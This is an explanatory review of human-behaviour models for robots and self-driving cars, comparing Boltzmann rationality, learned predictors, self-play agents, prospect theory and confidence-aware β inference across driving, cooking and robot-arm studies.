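An AI trained on few recordings of people will meet more situations its data didn't cover, so scarce data and distribution shift are largely the same problem. A Boltzmann model can still predict what a person will do in those situations because it assumes a goal for them, but that goal is always somewhat wrong, and more data can't fix a wrong assumption. Most direct comparisons of the two kinds of model come from research on driving.

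### Merging in front of another driver

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019; HRI stands for human-robot interaction) compared three ways for a robot car to learn to drive near a person. In the simulation, the car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes and a simulated human driver behind it in the middle or left lane. The car earns the most reward by moving into the left lane in front of the human, who slows down to make room. A car that doesn't expect this reaction waits for the human to pass.

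The first learner has no model of the driver and learns the car's policy directly through reinforcement learning. The second uses a black-box neural network to predict the driver's movements from both cars' recent movements and the car's own plan. The third, which has a "theory of mind", assumes that the driver maximises a weighted sum of known features, such as making progress and keeping clear of other cars. It learns only the weights. Like the car in Sadigh and colleagues' experiments, it also assumes that the driver knows the car's plan and chooses the best response.

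In the first experiment, the simulated driver behaved exactly as this theory assumes. Before collecting any interactions, Swamy and colleagues trained both driver models on recordings of the human driving alone. The two models made very similar forecasts but differed on how the driver would respond if the car changed its plan. The black box had no examples of a driver reacting to another car, so it predicted almost no response, and the car waited. The theory-based model already included a term for avoiding collisions, so it predicted that the driver would make room, and the car could merge in front from the start.

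| Learner | Source of its interaction data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | A driver near a car moving at constant speed | Good from the start, and better with more data |
| Black box | The same | No improvement |
| Black box, repeated collection | Its own drives near the human | No improvement |
| Black box, ideal exploration | Its own drives, plus drives by a planner that knew how the human would react | Similar reward to the theory, with about ten times the data |
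| No driver model | Its own drives near the human | Far lower reward, with several orders of magnitude more data |

The most surprising result is that repeated data collection failed. If a car's model doesn't predict that the driver will yield, the car never pulls in front, so it never records a driver yielding, and its next model is no better. Carroll and colleagues' proposal to keep recording people with each new agent could fail in the same way, unless the agent also tries actions that its current model predicts will turn out badly.

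The evidence for the ideal version is a little unclear, because Swamy and colleagues report that it reached the theory's level of performance but still waited, on average, for the human to pass. They trained each learner that had a driver model five times at every data size, and the learner without one four times. The learner without a driver model was also at a disadvantage because it had no information about how the cars move and no plan for the simulated driver to respond to.

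### Eight ways to be wrong about the driver

Swamy and colleagues then changed the simulated driver so that the theory no longer fitted.

| Altered driver | What the theory gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Obstructed view | The driver can't see cars in the blind spots |
| Over-cautious | The driver swerves away if the car angles slightly towards the lane |
| Short-sighted | The driver plans one step ahead instead of five |
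| Different sense of distance | The driver minds cars in the same lane more than cars alongside |
| Weaker controls | The driver can accelerate and turn only half as hard |
| Protective of blind spots | The driver dislikes having a car there |
| Panicking | The driver has weaker controls and stops if a car comes close behind |
| Aggressive | The driver tries to stay in front of the robot car |

When the learners could collect data on each altered driver, the theory earned more reward at first in every case. The black box later matched it in most cases but never surpassed it, even though Swamy and colleagues gave the black box ideal exploration data where they could.

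This doesn't mean that the theory predicted better. With the aggressive driver, it wrongly forecast that the human would slow down a lot. The car planned only a few steps ahead, too short a period for merging to be worthwhile under an accurate forecast. The wrong forecast made it merge, which earned more reward over the whole drive, so the forecasting error made up for the short planning period. Cutting in front of an aggressive driver counted as a success only under the reward that the researchers had written. They expect a black-box model with suitable data to do better in most other tasks.

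They also took the models trained on the original driver and tested them with the altered drivers, without new data. The short-sighted, weak and panicking drivers moved more slowly, which made merging easier, and the theory scored even higher than with the original driver. The black box predicted poorly because its training data had no examples of such slow driving. The theory also did better than the black box with the aggressive driver and the one with an obstructed view. Both models did about as well as before with the over-cautious driver and the one who protected blind spots.

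How much the choice of human model matters depends on the task. In an earlier version of the study, the car had to get a human driver out of its lane by approaching from behind. Almost any forecast of the driver's behavior led to the right plan, so Swamy and colleagues designed the merging task to make the driver's reaction matter.

### Switching between predictors

Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021), in *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, made a similar comparison with recordings of real drivers. Their end-to-end predictor is a recurrent network that forecasts the next 30 time steps directly from the last 10 time steps of traffic. Their planning-based predictor applies the Boltzmann formula to whole trajectories, with learned weights for speed, smoothness, following distance and safety. Both were given the path the driver would follow, such as the exit from a roundabout.

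The table shows the average distance in metres between the forecast and the real trajectory, first for data like the training data and then for the changed situation.

| Change | End-to-end, familiar | End-to-end, changed | Planning, familiar | Planning, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New roundabout exits | 0.53 | 2.96 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| New map | 0.37 | 1.69 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Noise in the observed positions | 0.36 | 7.09 | 0.82 | 1.04 |

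The end-to-end predictor was clearly better in familiar situations but much worse after each change. At the roundabout, it sometimes predicted a sharp turn towards the only exit in its training data, or a path straight through an obstacle. Even on familiar roads, it often predicted that a car waiting at a stop sign would move. Sun and colleagues suggest that large networks can learn to rely on a signal that merely accompanies a decision. For example, a network might learn to predict braking only once the brake lights are on, whereas a planner can infer that a driver approaching a stop sign will need to brake.

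The planning-based predictor made different mistakes. It treated the given path as a strict rule, so it failed when the map data assigned the driver the wrong path. It also sometimes predicted unnatural movements, because its features left out things drivers care about.

One remedy is to use the end-to-end predictor by default and switch to planning when a warning signal suggests a problem. Sun and colleagues tested four such signals. The last one appears twice because they tested it with a short and a long wait. The figures are average errors in metres after each change.

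| When to switch to planning | New exits | New map | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Five separately trained networks disagree | 1.27 | 0.94 | 2.27 |
| The recent movements look unlike the training data | 0.91 | – | 1.46 |
| A classifier rates the forecast as bad | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| The driver departs from the forecast within 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1.52 |
| The driver departs from it within 30 steps | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

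The last row has the lowest errors but isn't a usable result, because its signal requires 30 steps of driving and the 30-step forecast period is over by then. With five steps, the signal did worse than always planning in two of the three tests.

Disagreement between the five networks was an unreliable measure of uncertainty because they often made the same mistake. Sun and colleagues think this happened because the training algorithm steers all of them towards similar solutions. A designer who relies on disagreement could therefore be too confident in a forecast when caution is most needed.

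The classifier was the best practical signal. It learned from the training data to recognise forecasts with errors more than two standard deviations above the average. It still worked in unfamiliar places because forecasts that leave the road or ignore a stop sign look wrong anywhere. In familiar situations, using it changed the error by only about a centimetre. However, it can miss a forecast that is plausible but wrong, such as one that a driver who always yields will go first at a junction.

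Hu, Sun and Tomizuka (2019), in *Generic Prediction Architecture Considering both Rational and Irrational Driving Behaviors*, combine the two kinds of forecast. They trained a generative model on most of 1,120 recorded encounters at a roundabout, then tested it on four invented encounters that differed only in how fast a car approached. At the two middle speeds, most or all of the sampled futures ended in a collision, although either driver could have avoided it by braking. Their method adds the best plan to the samples, reweights them all by the exponential of minus their cost, and samples again. In one example, this reduced the share of predicted collisions from 70% to 30%. They keep some collisions in the forecast as a warning. However, they set the mixing weight by hand here, and the example doesn't show that 30% is closer to the truth than 70%.

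All these methods evaluate forecasts by their accuracy. Sripathy and colleagues' switching method, designed to save computation, instead estimates how much a better forecast would change the car's plan and reward. That criterion suits coordination better, but the method needs a more accurate model to switch to, and in a new situation the designer may not know which model is more accurate.

### Starting a clone from optimal play

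*Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) combines assumed goals with recordings of people. An ordinary clone starts with random weights, so it has to learn even the basics of cooking from the recordings. Yang and colleagues instead start the clone with the weights of an agent trained by self-play across many Overcooked kitchens. The clone then only has to learn from the recordings how people depart from good play.

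They generated their kitchens from about 10¹³ possible layouts. The human data came from one 400-step game in each of 40 kitchens, or about 32,000 examples counting both cooks. Knott and colleagues used roughly 24,000 for a single kitchen. The clones also had to take a full 910-number description of the kitchen as input, because hand-designed inputs like those of the 2019 clones would be hard to write for so many layouts.

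In five test kitchens, pairs of plain clones scored zero. They did some of the early jobs and then got stuck. Clones that started from self-play weights finished soups and came much closer to the human score. Cross-entropy didn't show this difference. It was 1.60 for the plain clone and 1.70 for the clone that started from self-play weights, or 1.61 when Yang and colleagues trained only the network's last layer. The plain clone reached its cross-entropy of 1.60 largely by overestimating how often people wait.

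Yang and colleagues describe their method as vastly more data-efficient. They tested it with only one amount of data from varied kitchens, so the results show that their clone works where a plain one fails, but not how many recordings the method saves. The method also shifts work from collecting recordings to training, since the self-play agent practised in about 1.5 million kitchens.

They then trained an AI partner with each kind of clone. When paired with a simulated human, the agent trained with plain clones did worse than the self-play agent. All the agents started from self-play weights, so training with a poor human model seems to have made the agent worse. Even a crude clone helped in the 2019 experiments, but that clone had learned from recordings of the test kitchen itself and used simpler inputs.

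Agents trained with the improved clones scored highest in almost all the test kitchens, though sometimes by a small margin. They had never trained in those kitchens, but in most of them, one of these agents did about as well as, or better than, an agent trained there with a clone built from that kitchen's data.

These results are less general than they look because the simulated human planned a sensible route to its next job, and its only error was doing nothing on half of all steps. Starting from optimal play suits such a person well. Someone who always uses the wrong pot would be harder to model, because the recordings would have to override the starting weights. Yang and colleagues got similar preliminary results with simulated humans that also chose worse actions at random, but random errors don't test how the model handles repeated mistakes.

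### Large traffic models and drivers trained by self-play

Driving researchers have since tried to close the gaps with much more data. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports that large learned traffic models keep improving with more computing power, including in closed-loop tests, where a model's earlier moves determine the situations it faces next. To make the best use of added computing power, model size should grow 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. This suggests that the gaps shrink with scale, but average performance can improve while rare situations remain hard.

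Some situations are rare in recordings because good drivers avoid them. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows a car that starts close to the edge of the road. A cloned driver steers too little and drifts off, whereas one trained by self-play slows down and returns to its lane. Self-play agents often get into this kind of trouble during training and learn to recover. This is one illustrative example, but the same problem makes clones get stuck in Overcooked.

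Self-play needs no recordings of how people drive. The best-known example is Gigaflow (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025), which drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days of training, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026). But self-play can produce habits that people don't share, on the road as well as in a kitchen. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues point out that a reward for arriving safely doesn't rule out driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. They count nine separately tuned reward terms in Gigaflow, which also varied its training conditions.

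More training alone doesn't remove the problem. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* describes drivers trained for 10¹¹ steps with a simple and a more complex reward. Extra training did not close the gap between their collisions in traffic made up of self-play drivers and in traffic that followed a standard rule-based model. The paper attributes Gigaflow's better generalisation to varying the reward weights during training, which makes the copies drive differently from one another. This resembles training with varied partners in Overcooked.

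*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to apply Gigaflow's ideas, with the aim of driving in Tartu, Estonia. The self-play drivers negotiated intersections without collisions and almost always turned from the correct lane. But they did worse than Gigaflow on two standard benchmarks, ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate. One would expect this overreliance from an agent that has only encountered cooperative copies of itself.

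Other work extends self-play to new cities and more types of road user. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a driving policy to a new city by self-play on the city's map, without recordings of local human driving. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, each with their own goals and ways of moving. Even with more maps and road users, self-play may still produce conventions that differ from people's.

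### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues keep self-play but add a small clone as an anchor. If c(a | s) is the clone's probability for an action, they train the agent's policy π to minimise

L_RL + λ × average of Σ c(a | s) ln(c(a | s)/π(a | s)),

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss and λ sets the strength of the anchor. The sum is the KL divergence again, this time from the clone to the agent, so it is large when the agent nearly rules out something that the clone considers likely. If the choice is between braking and carrying on, and the clone brakes 30% of the time while the agent brakes 1%, the sum is 0.78. The average covers the situations that the agent reaches during self-play.

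The agents received a reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. They trained for 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Cornelisse and colleagues compared them with SMART, a learned traffic model, in 10,000 scenes where the other vehicles followed recorded paths.

| Driver | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
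|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of data, the anchor cut at-fault collisions to a third of the self-play rate and made them less severe. In one comparison, about 50 of the self-play driver's 213 at-fault collisions exceeded 15 miles per hour, compared with about one of the anchored driver's 62. The anchored driver took longer to arrive, kept larger distances and yielded more.

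However, the anchored driver left the road more often, so its share of fully successful drives was 96.8%, almost the same as the 96.7% for plain self-play. With only 10 minutes of data, the share fell to 94.1%. The simulation also took its maps, starting positions and destinations from the same recordings, so the 30 minutes of data weren't the only information that came from human driving.

The replayed cars can't react, so they are poor stand-ins for other drivers. Agents trained directly against the replays had even fewer at-fault collisions, 0.2% to 0.3%, but collided more often than the anchored agents when they drove with copies of themselves. A low collision rate with replays can therefore mean that an agent has adapted to traffic that never responds. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the anchored agents' collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Nobody has yet shown that the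 anchored agents coordinate better with live drivers.

SMART scored highest on realism, at 0.755, compared with 0.725 for the anchored driver and 0.680 for plain self-play. But even with 52 days of data, it caused more collisions than the anchored driver, so the most human-like traffic model was again not the best driver.

*TerraZero* (2026) objects that an anchor ties behaviour to the recorded data and stops self-play from exploring freely beyond it. The concern is fair, because the penalty also applies in situations where a clone trained on 30 minutes of driving had little relevant data. But the anchored drivers performed much better than the clones that anchored them, so the reward must have corrected at least some of the clones' mistakes. A larger anchor should have fewer gaps. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large pretrained traffic model as its anchor, but Cornelisse and colleagues note that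 running such a model during training takes a lot of compute and limited *SPACeR* to a twentieth as many simulated steps.

### Where each kind of model degrades

A learned predictor gets worse as the share of unfamiliar situations grows, and the errors Sun and colleagues measured give a rough idea of how large that share can get before planning becomes more accurate. If x is the share of driving on a new map, the average error is 0.37 + 1.32x metres for the end-to-end predictor and 0.82 + 0.24x metres for the planning-based one, so planning has the lower average error once x exceeds about 42%. The same calculation gives a threshold of 8% for the new exits and 7% for noisy observations. A designer who worries more about a few very large errors than about many small ones should switch to planning at a lower share.

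A planning-based predictor depends less on how many situations its data covers and more on whether its list of human goals includes those that matter for the task. In the merging experiment, seven of the eight altered drivers still tried to avoid collisions, so the predictor's assumption about the goal most relevant to merging still held. More recordings can improve the predictor's weights but can't add a missing feature or correct a wrong map. It therefore falls behind data-driven models in familiar situations with plenty of data.

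Self-play works less well when success depends on a convention that the reward doesn't specify, such as who goes first at a junction. A small clone can supply some of these conventions, but how it is used matters a lot. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the plain clone was the agent's only partner, so the agent had to adapt to a cook who kept getting stuck. In the driving experiment, the agent practised with increasingly competent copies of itself, and the clone only discouraged it from driving in ways that people don't. When recordings are scarce, it therefore seems safer to use a clone to keep the agent's behaviour close to people's than to make it the only training partner.

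## When does assumed rationality make driving predictions unsafe?

Most of the driving comparisons so far measured average forecast error, but a wrong forecast is dangerous only when it changes what the car does. Suppose a car could merge in front of another driver or wait for the next gap. Waiting carries a penalty of 10. Merging carries no penalty if the driver yields and a penalty of 100 if the driver doesn't, because someone then has to brake hard or swerve. If p is the probability that the driver doesn't yield, the expected penalty for merging is 100p, so the car should merge only if p is below 0.10.

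If the car's model puts p, the probability that the other driver fails to yield, at 0.05, the car calculates an expected loss of 5 from going and 10 from waiting, so it goes. If this driver actually fails to yield 40% of the time, the expected loss from going is 40, four times the loss from waiting.

| Forecast of p | True p | What the car does | Expected cost | Cost of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
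| 0.05 | 0.08 | Goes | 8 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | Goes | 40 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | Waits | 10 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | Waits | 10 | 10 |

The forecast in the last row is off by 20 percentage points but doesn't change the decision. When an error does change the decision, a forecast that is too high adds at most 10 to the loss per merge, while one that is too low can lead to a loss up to 90 greater than that from waiting.

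If yielding is worth 3 more to the driver than not yielding and β is 1, a Boltzmann model assigns a probability p of about 0.05 to the driver not yielding. That is too low for a driver who wrongly believes they have priority or who never checks the relevant mirror. The car described earlier, which assumes the driver always makes the best choice, would set p to zero.

The forecast is harder to trust when a possible accident is more serious. If a conflict carries a penalty of 10,000, the car should go only if p is below 0.001. Suppose yielding is now worth 7 more to the driver than not yielding. The forecast is 0.0009 at β = 1, so the car goes, but at β = 0.8 it is 0.0037, nearly four times the threshold. The decision then depends on the far tail of the exponential formula, and checking a probability that small takes thousands of similar merges.

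### How prospect theory bends values and probabilities

Drivers often have to weigh a small, likely gain against a large, unlikely loss, and people make consistent errors in such choices. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, built these errors into a robot's model of people. They used cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. The theory first replaces each reward R with a perceived value:

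v(R) = R^a for gains, and −λ(−R)^b for losses.

With a and b below 1, the difference between 100 and 110 feels smaller than the difference between 0 and 10. With λ above 1, losses weigh more than gains of the same size. The theory then replaces each probability with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

At γ = 0.67, a 5% chance counts as about 12% and a 95% chance as about 84%. Gains and losses can have different values of γ. If an action has several possible outcomes, the method ranks them and applies the weighting function w to their cumulative probabilities.

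The perceived values then go into the Boltzmann formula, as in the driver model by Sun and colleagues, so a person's most likely choice can now be the worse one.

### The yellow light

Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a fine. The light turned red either 5% or 95% of the time. Some questions gave no probability, some stated it, and others described what had happened to earlier cars, such as 19 red lights in 380 attempts. People answered once with an eight-second limit and once without.

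The paper doesn't give the late fine, but it reports that accelerating was the better choice at 5% and stopping was better at 95%. Accelerating cost $25 on average in the first case and $475 in the second, so the fine must have been between those amounts.

Most people chose to stop in every condition, even when the light rarely turned red. Suppose the late fine was $40. Accelerating then costs $15 less on average than stopping. But if people treat a 5% chance of a ticket as 12%, the risk feels like a cost of about $60, and stopping seems better. Loss aversion can't explain the choice by itself, because the ticket and the fine are both losses and λ multiplies them equally.

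Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the answers and measured the KL divergence between the real and predicted shares of people who stopped. They report the logarithm of the divergence, and lower scores are better. The prospect-theory model averaged −5.7 and the noisily rational model −3.3 (p < .001). All of the advantage came from the 5% condition, since the models did about equally well at 95% (p = .67), where most people made the better choice.

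This comparison favours prospect theory, the more flexible model, because Kwon and colleagues scored each model on the same answers they had fitted it to. Prospect theory has five more parameters than noisy rationality, and they acknowledge that it could overfit when data are scarce. They also seem to have run their significance tests on 30 random draws of each model's parameters rather than on participants, so the p-values give little information about how the result would vary with other people.

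A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix avoids the first problem. Seventeen people played two maze games in which they were 95% sure which of two reward maps applied. The researchers fitted both models to each person's choices in one game and tested them on the other. Prospect theory predicted the choices in the test game better (p < .05). Twelve of the 17 gave up a certain 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. Fifteen also turned down a better option to avoid a 5% chance of losing 10 points. Many people therefore took too much risk in one choice and too little in the other, so a simple adjustment for cautious or bold players can't account for their behavior.

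The traffic-light study is weaker evidence about safety than about prediction, because people erred by stopping. If a car waiting to turn left across their path assumed they were noisily rational, it would predict that many of them would accelerate, so it would wait unnecessarily but wouldn't cause a crash. The dangerous mistake is to accelerate when stopping is better. Kwon and colleagues tested that case only with simulated drivers, at a light that turned red 95% of the time. The prospect-theory model, unlike the noisily rational one, could match these aggressive drivers.

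### Stacking cups with a robot

In the paper's second task, people worked with a robot arm to stack five cups into one of two towers. The stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. The unstable one took less effort and earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points.

A Boltzmann model therefore gives the unstable tower a probability of at least one half. Prospect theory can reverse this preference. With a = 0.7, 20 points are valued at 8.1 and 105 points at 26.0. At γ = 0.67, the 20% chance of success counts as 26%, so the unstable tower is worth about 6.7, less than the stable tower's 8.1. With a rationality coefficient of 1, the prospect theory model gives the stable tower a probability of about 0.80, compared with 0.27 under the noisily rational model.

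In an online survey of 50 people, most chose the stable tower. The prospect-theory model scored −8.7 and the noisily rational model −1.3. If 85% of people chose the stable tower, a coin flip would score about the same as the noisily rational model. A coin flip is the closest that model can come to people's choices with any non-negative β, for the reason given in the discussion of repeated mistakes.

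In the laboratory, ten people then each completed ten practice rounds before building one tower with a robot that used the noisily rational model and one with a robot that used prospect theory. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisily rational robot often reached for the cup the person wanted and had to replan. People finished faster with the prospect-theory robot (t(9) = 2.89, p < .05), and its arm travelled a shorter distance.

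Kwon and colleagues treat the distance the robot's arm moved as a measure of safety because interference made the robot take longer paths. They report p < .05 for this difference too, but the published t(9) = 2.24 corresponds to a two-sided p of about .052. The study is good evidence that a better model of a consistent human error can make teamwork smoother, but only indirect evidence about injuries, since nobody was in danger and a longer arm movement is not a near miss.

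The result also depended on how close the options were. When Kwon and colleagues made one option much better than the other in a separate check during the driving study, people chose the better one in 93% of trials. Prospect theory therefore matters most when a driver faces a close decision, as at many merges and yellow lights.

### Merging at a real roundabout

In their 2019 study of prospect theory, Sun and colleagues predicted whether drivers in recordings of real traffic would enter a roundabout in front of a car already on it or wait. The entering driver can't be sure the other car will yield, so going is a gamble and waiting is safe. The model estimates the chance of yielding from how soon each car would reach the point where their paths cross. The driver's utility depends on speed, acceleration, smoothness and safety, and the researchers learned its weights from other recordings.

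The data covered 67 pairs of cars, cut into 2,680 one-second clips. The prospect-theory model predicted 95.5% of decisions correctly, compared with 81.8% for a rule based only on arrival times. A neural network scored 97% when the researchers divided the clips at random, but 65% when they kept all the clips from each pair together. In the random split, the network had trained on other clips from the encounters it was tested on.

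The fitted exponent for gains was 0.98, so perceived values were almost the same as real ones. The fitted γ was 0.67, so nearly all the distortion was in the probabilities. This agrees with experiments on people's choices in other fields. However, Sun and colleagues didn't test a Boltzmann model with undistorted probabilities, so the improvement over the arrival-time rule could come from their features and learned weights rather than from prospect theory. The two percentages are also consistent with a test set of only 22 decisions, with 21 and 18 correct, in which case the difference is only three decisions.

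Driving researchers still use the idea. The 2026 survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* describes a related theory of how drivers choose their speed, in which they weigh arriving sooner against the risk of a collision and misjudge the probabilities in a way that favours caution.

### Lowering β when a person departs from the forecast

Supporters of the Boltzmann model can keep it while accepting that people make consistent errors, because the car doesn't have to identify why its forecasts are failing as long as it detects the failures quickly and drives more carefully. *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, by Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, starts from the premise that no model is perfect, so a robot may choose a plan that only appears safe.

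Their article extends *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), which interprets β as the robot's confidence in its model instead of as a trait of the person. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these by Bayes' rule after every action it observes. It also gives older evidence less weight, because a model that works now may fail a minute later.

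In the merge example, suppose yielding is still worth 3 more to the driver, and β is either 1, with a prior probability of 95%, or 0.1. As the cars approach each other, the driver repeatedly keeps their speed when the model predicted they would slow down. For simplicity, each of these choices has the same difference in value as the final decision, and old evidence keeps its full weight.

| Times the driver didn't slow down | Probability that β is 0.1 | Forecast that the driver won't yield |
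|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.42 |

The car would have merged before the first observation, but it waits after a single surprising one. If the driver fails to yield 40% of the time, waiting reduces the expected loss from 40 to 10. This is a strong reply because it doesn't require recordings of people's errors or a theory of why they make them.

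Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people walking through a room in three set-ups. They replayed the 48 walks around a simulated quadcopter, which rejected any plan with an estimated collision probability above 1%. When people walked round a coffee spill that the robot's model didn't include, the quadcopter that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance. Versions with β fixed at 0.05 or 10 came closer to people and took longer to arrive. When people headed for a destination that the model didn't include, all three versions kept similar distances, but the one that inferred β was several seconds faster.

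The method assumes that the walkers won't react to the quadcopter, and in this case they couldn't, because their movements were replayed. The earlier merging experiments showed that this assumption is a serious limitation for a merging car.

### Game-theoretic versions

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, added the driver's reaction to the robot car. Their car infers both β and whether the other driver is a follower, who adapts to the car's plan, or a leader, who expects the car to adapt. It uses these estimates in a safety monitor, a program that takes over the controls when the robot car might no longer be able to avoid a crash.

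The usual monitor guards against everything the other driver could physically do, so it intervenes very often. Tian and colleagues' version ignores the driver's most improbable manoeuvres. If β falls, more manoeuvres become probable and their monitor again guards against nearly all of them. The table shows how often each monitor took over in simulated roundabout merges, with 20 runs for each type of driver.

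| Simulated driver | Usual monitor | Monitor with inferred β |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Follows it with random errors | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Distracted, never reacts | 42.1 | 41.7 |

Neither monitor allowed a collision. When Tian and colleagues removed only the inference of β, the car collided with the distracted driver in 25% of runs. With that inference, the car avoided those collisions by overriding the planner nearly four times as often. Inferring β therefore made a clear difference, although the true collision rate could still be as high as about 14%, given no collisions in 20 runs.

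They also replayed 200 encounters from recordings of real traffic. Their monitor flagged fewer of them as unsafe than the usual monitor did, but it still flagged some things that human drivers did without crashing. Replaying recordings can't show whether a real driver would have responded well to a car that used the monitor.

### What a lower β leaves out

In the merge example, lowering β can't raise the predicted probability that the driver won't yield above 0.50, for the reason given earlier. But 0.50 is still far above the threshold of 0.10, so the car waits. Lowering β can therefore keep the car safe even if the prediction about the driver is wrong, as long as waiting is safe.

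Now suppose the driver has priority, so going first is worth more to them, but they always stop and wave others through. The car's estimated probability that the driver will go never drops below 0.50, so the car waits every time, incurring a penalty of 10, when it could merge with no penalty. If the driver is also waiting for the car, neither moves. A model that had learned this driver's habit, or that most drivers stop at that junction, would let the car merge.

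β is a single number, so it also can't represent how a person departs from the forecast. A driver who brakes too early and one who brakes too late can lower β equally, so the car becomes cautious with both, although only the second is dangerous to merge in front of.

The car also can't adapt until it observes surprising behaviour, and some consistent errors have no earlier signs. Someone may drive sensibly for several minutes and then misread one type of junction. In the example above, five moments of expected behaviour would lower the forecast from 0.07 to 0.05, so the car would be most confident just before the driver made the mistake. Prospect theory can help because it predicts certain errors from the situation, before the driver has made one.

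These approaches can be combined. Kwon and colleagues' model still contains a rationality coefficient, so a designer could use prospect theory to predict known biases and infer the coefficient online to account for errors the theory misses. But the coefficient would only treat those errors as more randomness, without identifying them.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The roundabout studies used road recordings, but their models never controlled a car among real drivers. The most direct recent test of an inferred β with people took place in a laboratory. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a wheeled robot patrolled a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room while up to five people walked between changing destinations. The robot inferred each person's β and destination together. It simulated 8,192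 possible futures in parallel on a graphics card, which let it update the forecast for one person about 125 times a second.

With several people in the room, the robot was too cautious, because their predicted positions filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues reduced this by ruling out fast movements for anyone who appeared on camera to be standing still. The robot also had near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to differences between the model and real behaviour. People also changed course in response to the robot, which the model didn't allow for. Lu and colleagues don't report the number of near-misses or compare another prediction model in the room, so their results can't show how much inferring β helped.

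Recent work on merging suggests designers should also look for consistent patterns in human data. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) compares people with two language models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a simplified merge. People were more likely to go first if they were on course to reach the merge point well ahead of the other car. But for the same projected lead, they were less likely to go first if they were the faster car, possibly because the faster car starts further back. Neither language model reproduced this speed effect. The simulated drivers based on o3 had no collisions, but both cars adjusted to resolve the conflict in 94.5% of merges, which didn't match the human data. A car tested only against these simulated drivers might learn to rely on adjustments that people don't make.

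Noisy rationality also remains common in game-theoretic driving models. The 2025 survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* describes lane-changing models based on quantal response equilibrium, in which each driver chooses noisily and allows for the other's noise. According to the survey, these models produce more realistic merges. However, a model that is realistic on average can still mispredict a driver with an unusual habit.

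The planner in *Driving is a Game* (2025) can fall back on a learned forecast, rather than random behaviour, when a person isn't responding as a rational driver would. It starts with a learned forecast for each road user and revises it by working out that person's best response to the car's plan. It then compares both versions with the person's observed movements and gives more weight to the one that fits better. The learned forecast can make a consistent error the most likely action, provided the error was common enough in the training data. The paper reports better results than existing methods on benchmarks of routine, interactive and unfamiliar driving situations. Measuring how much of that gain comes from the learned fallback would require a comparison with the same planner using an inferred β instead.
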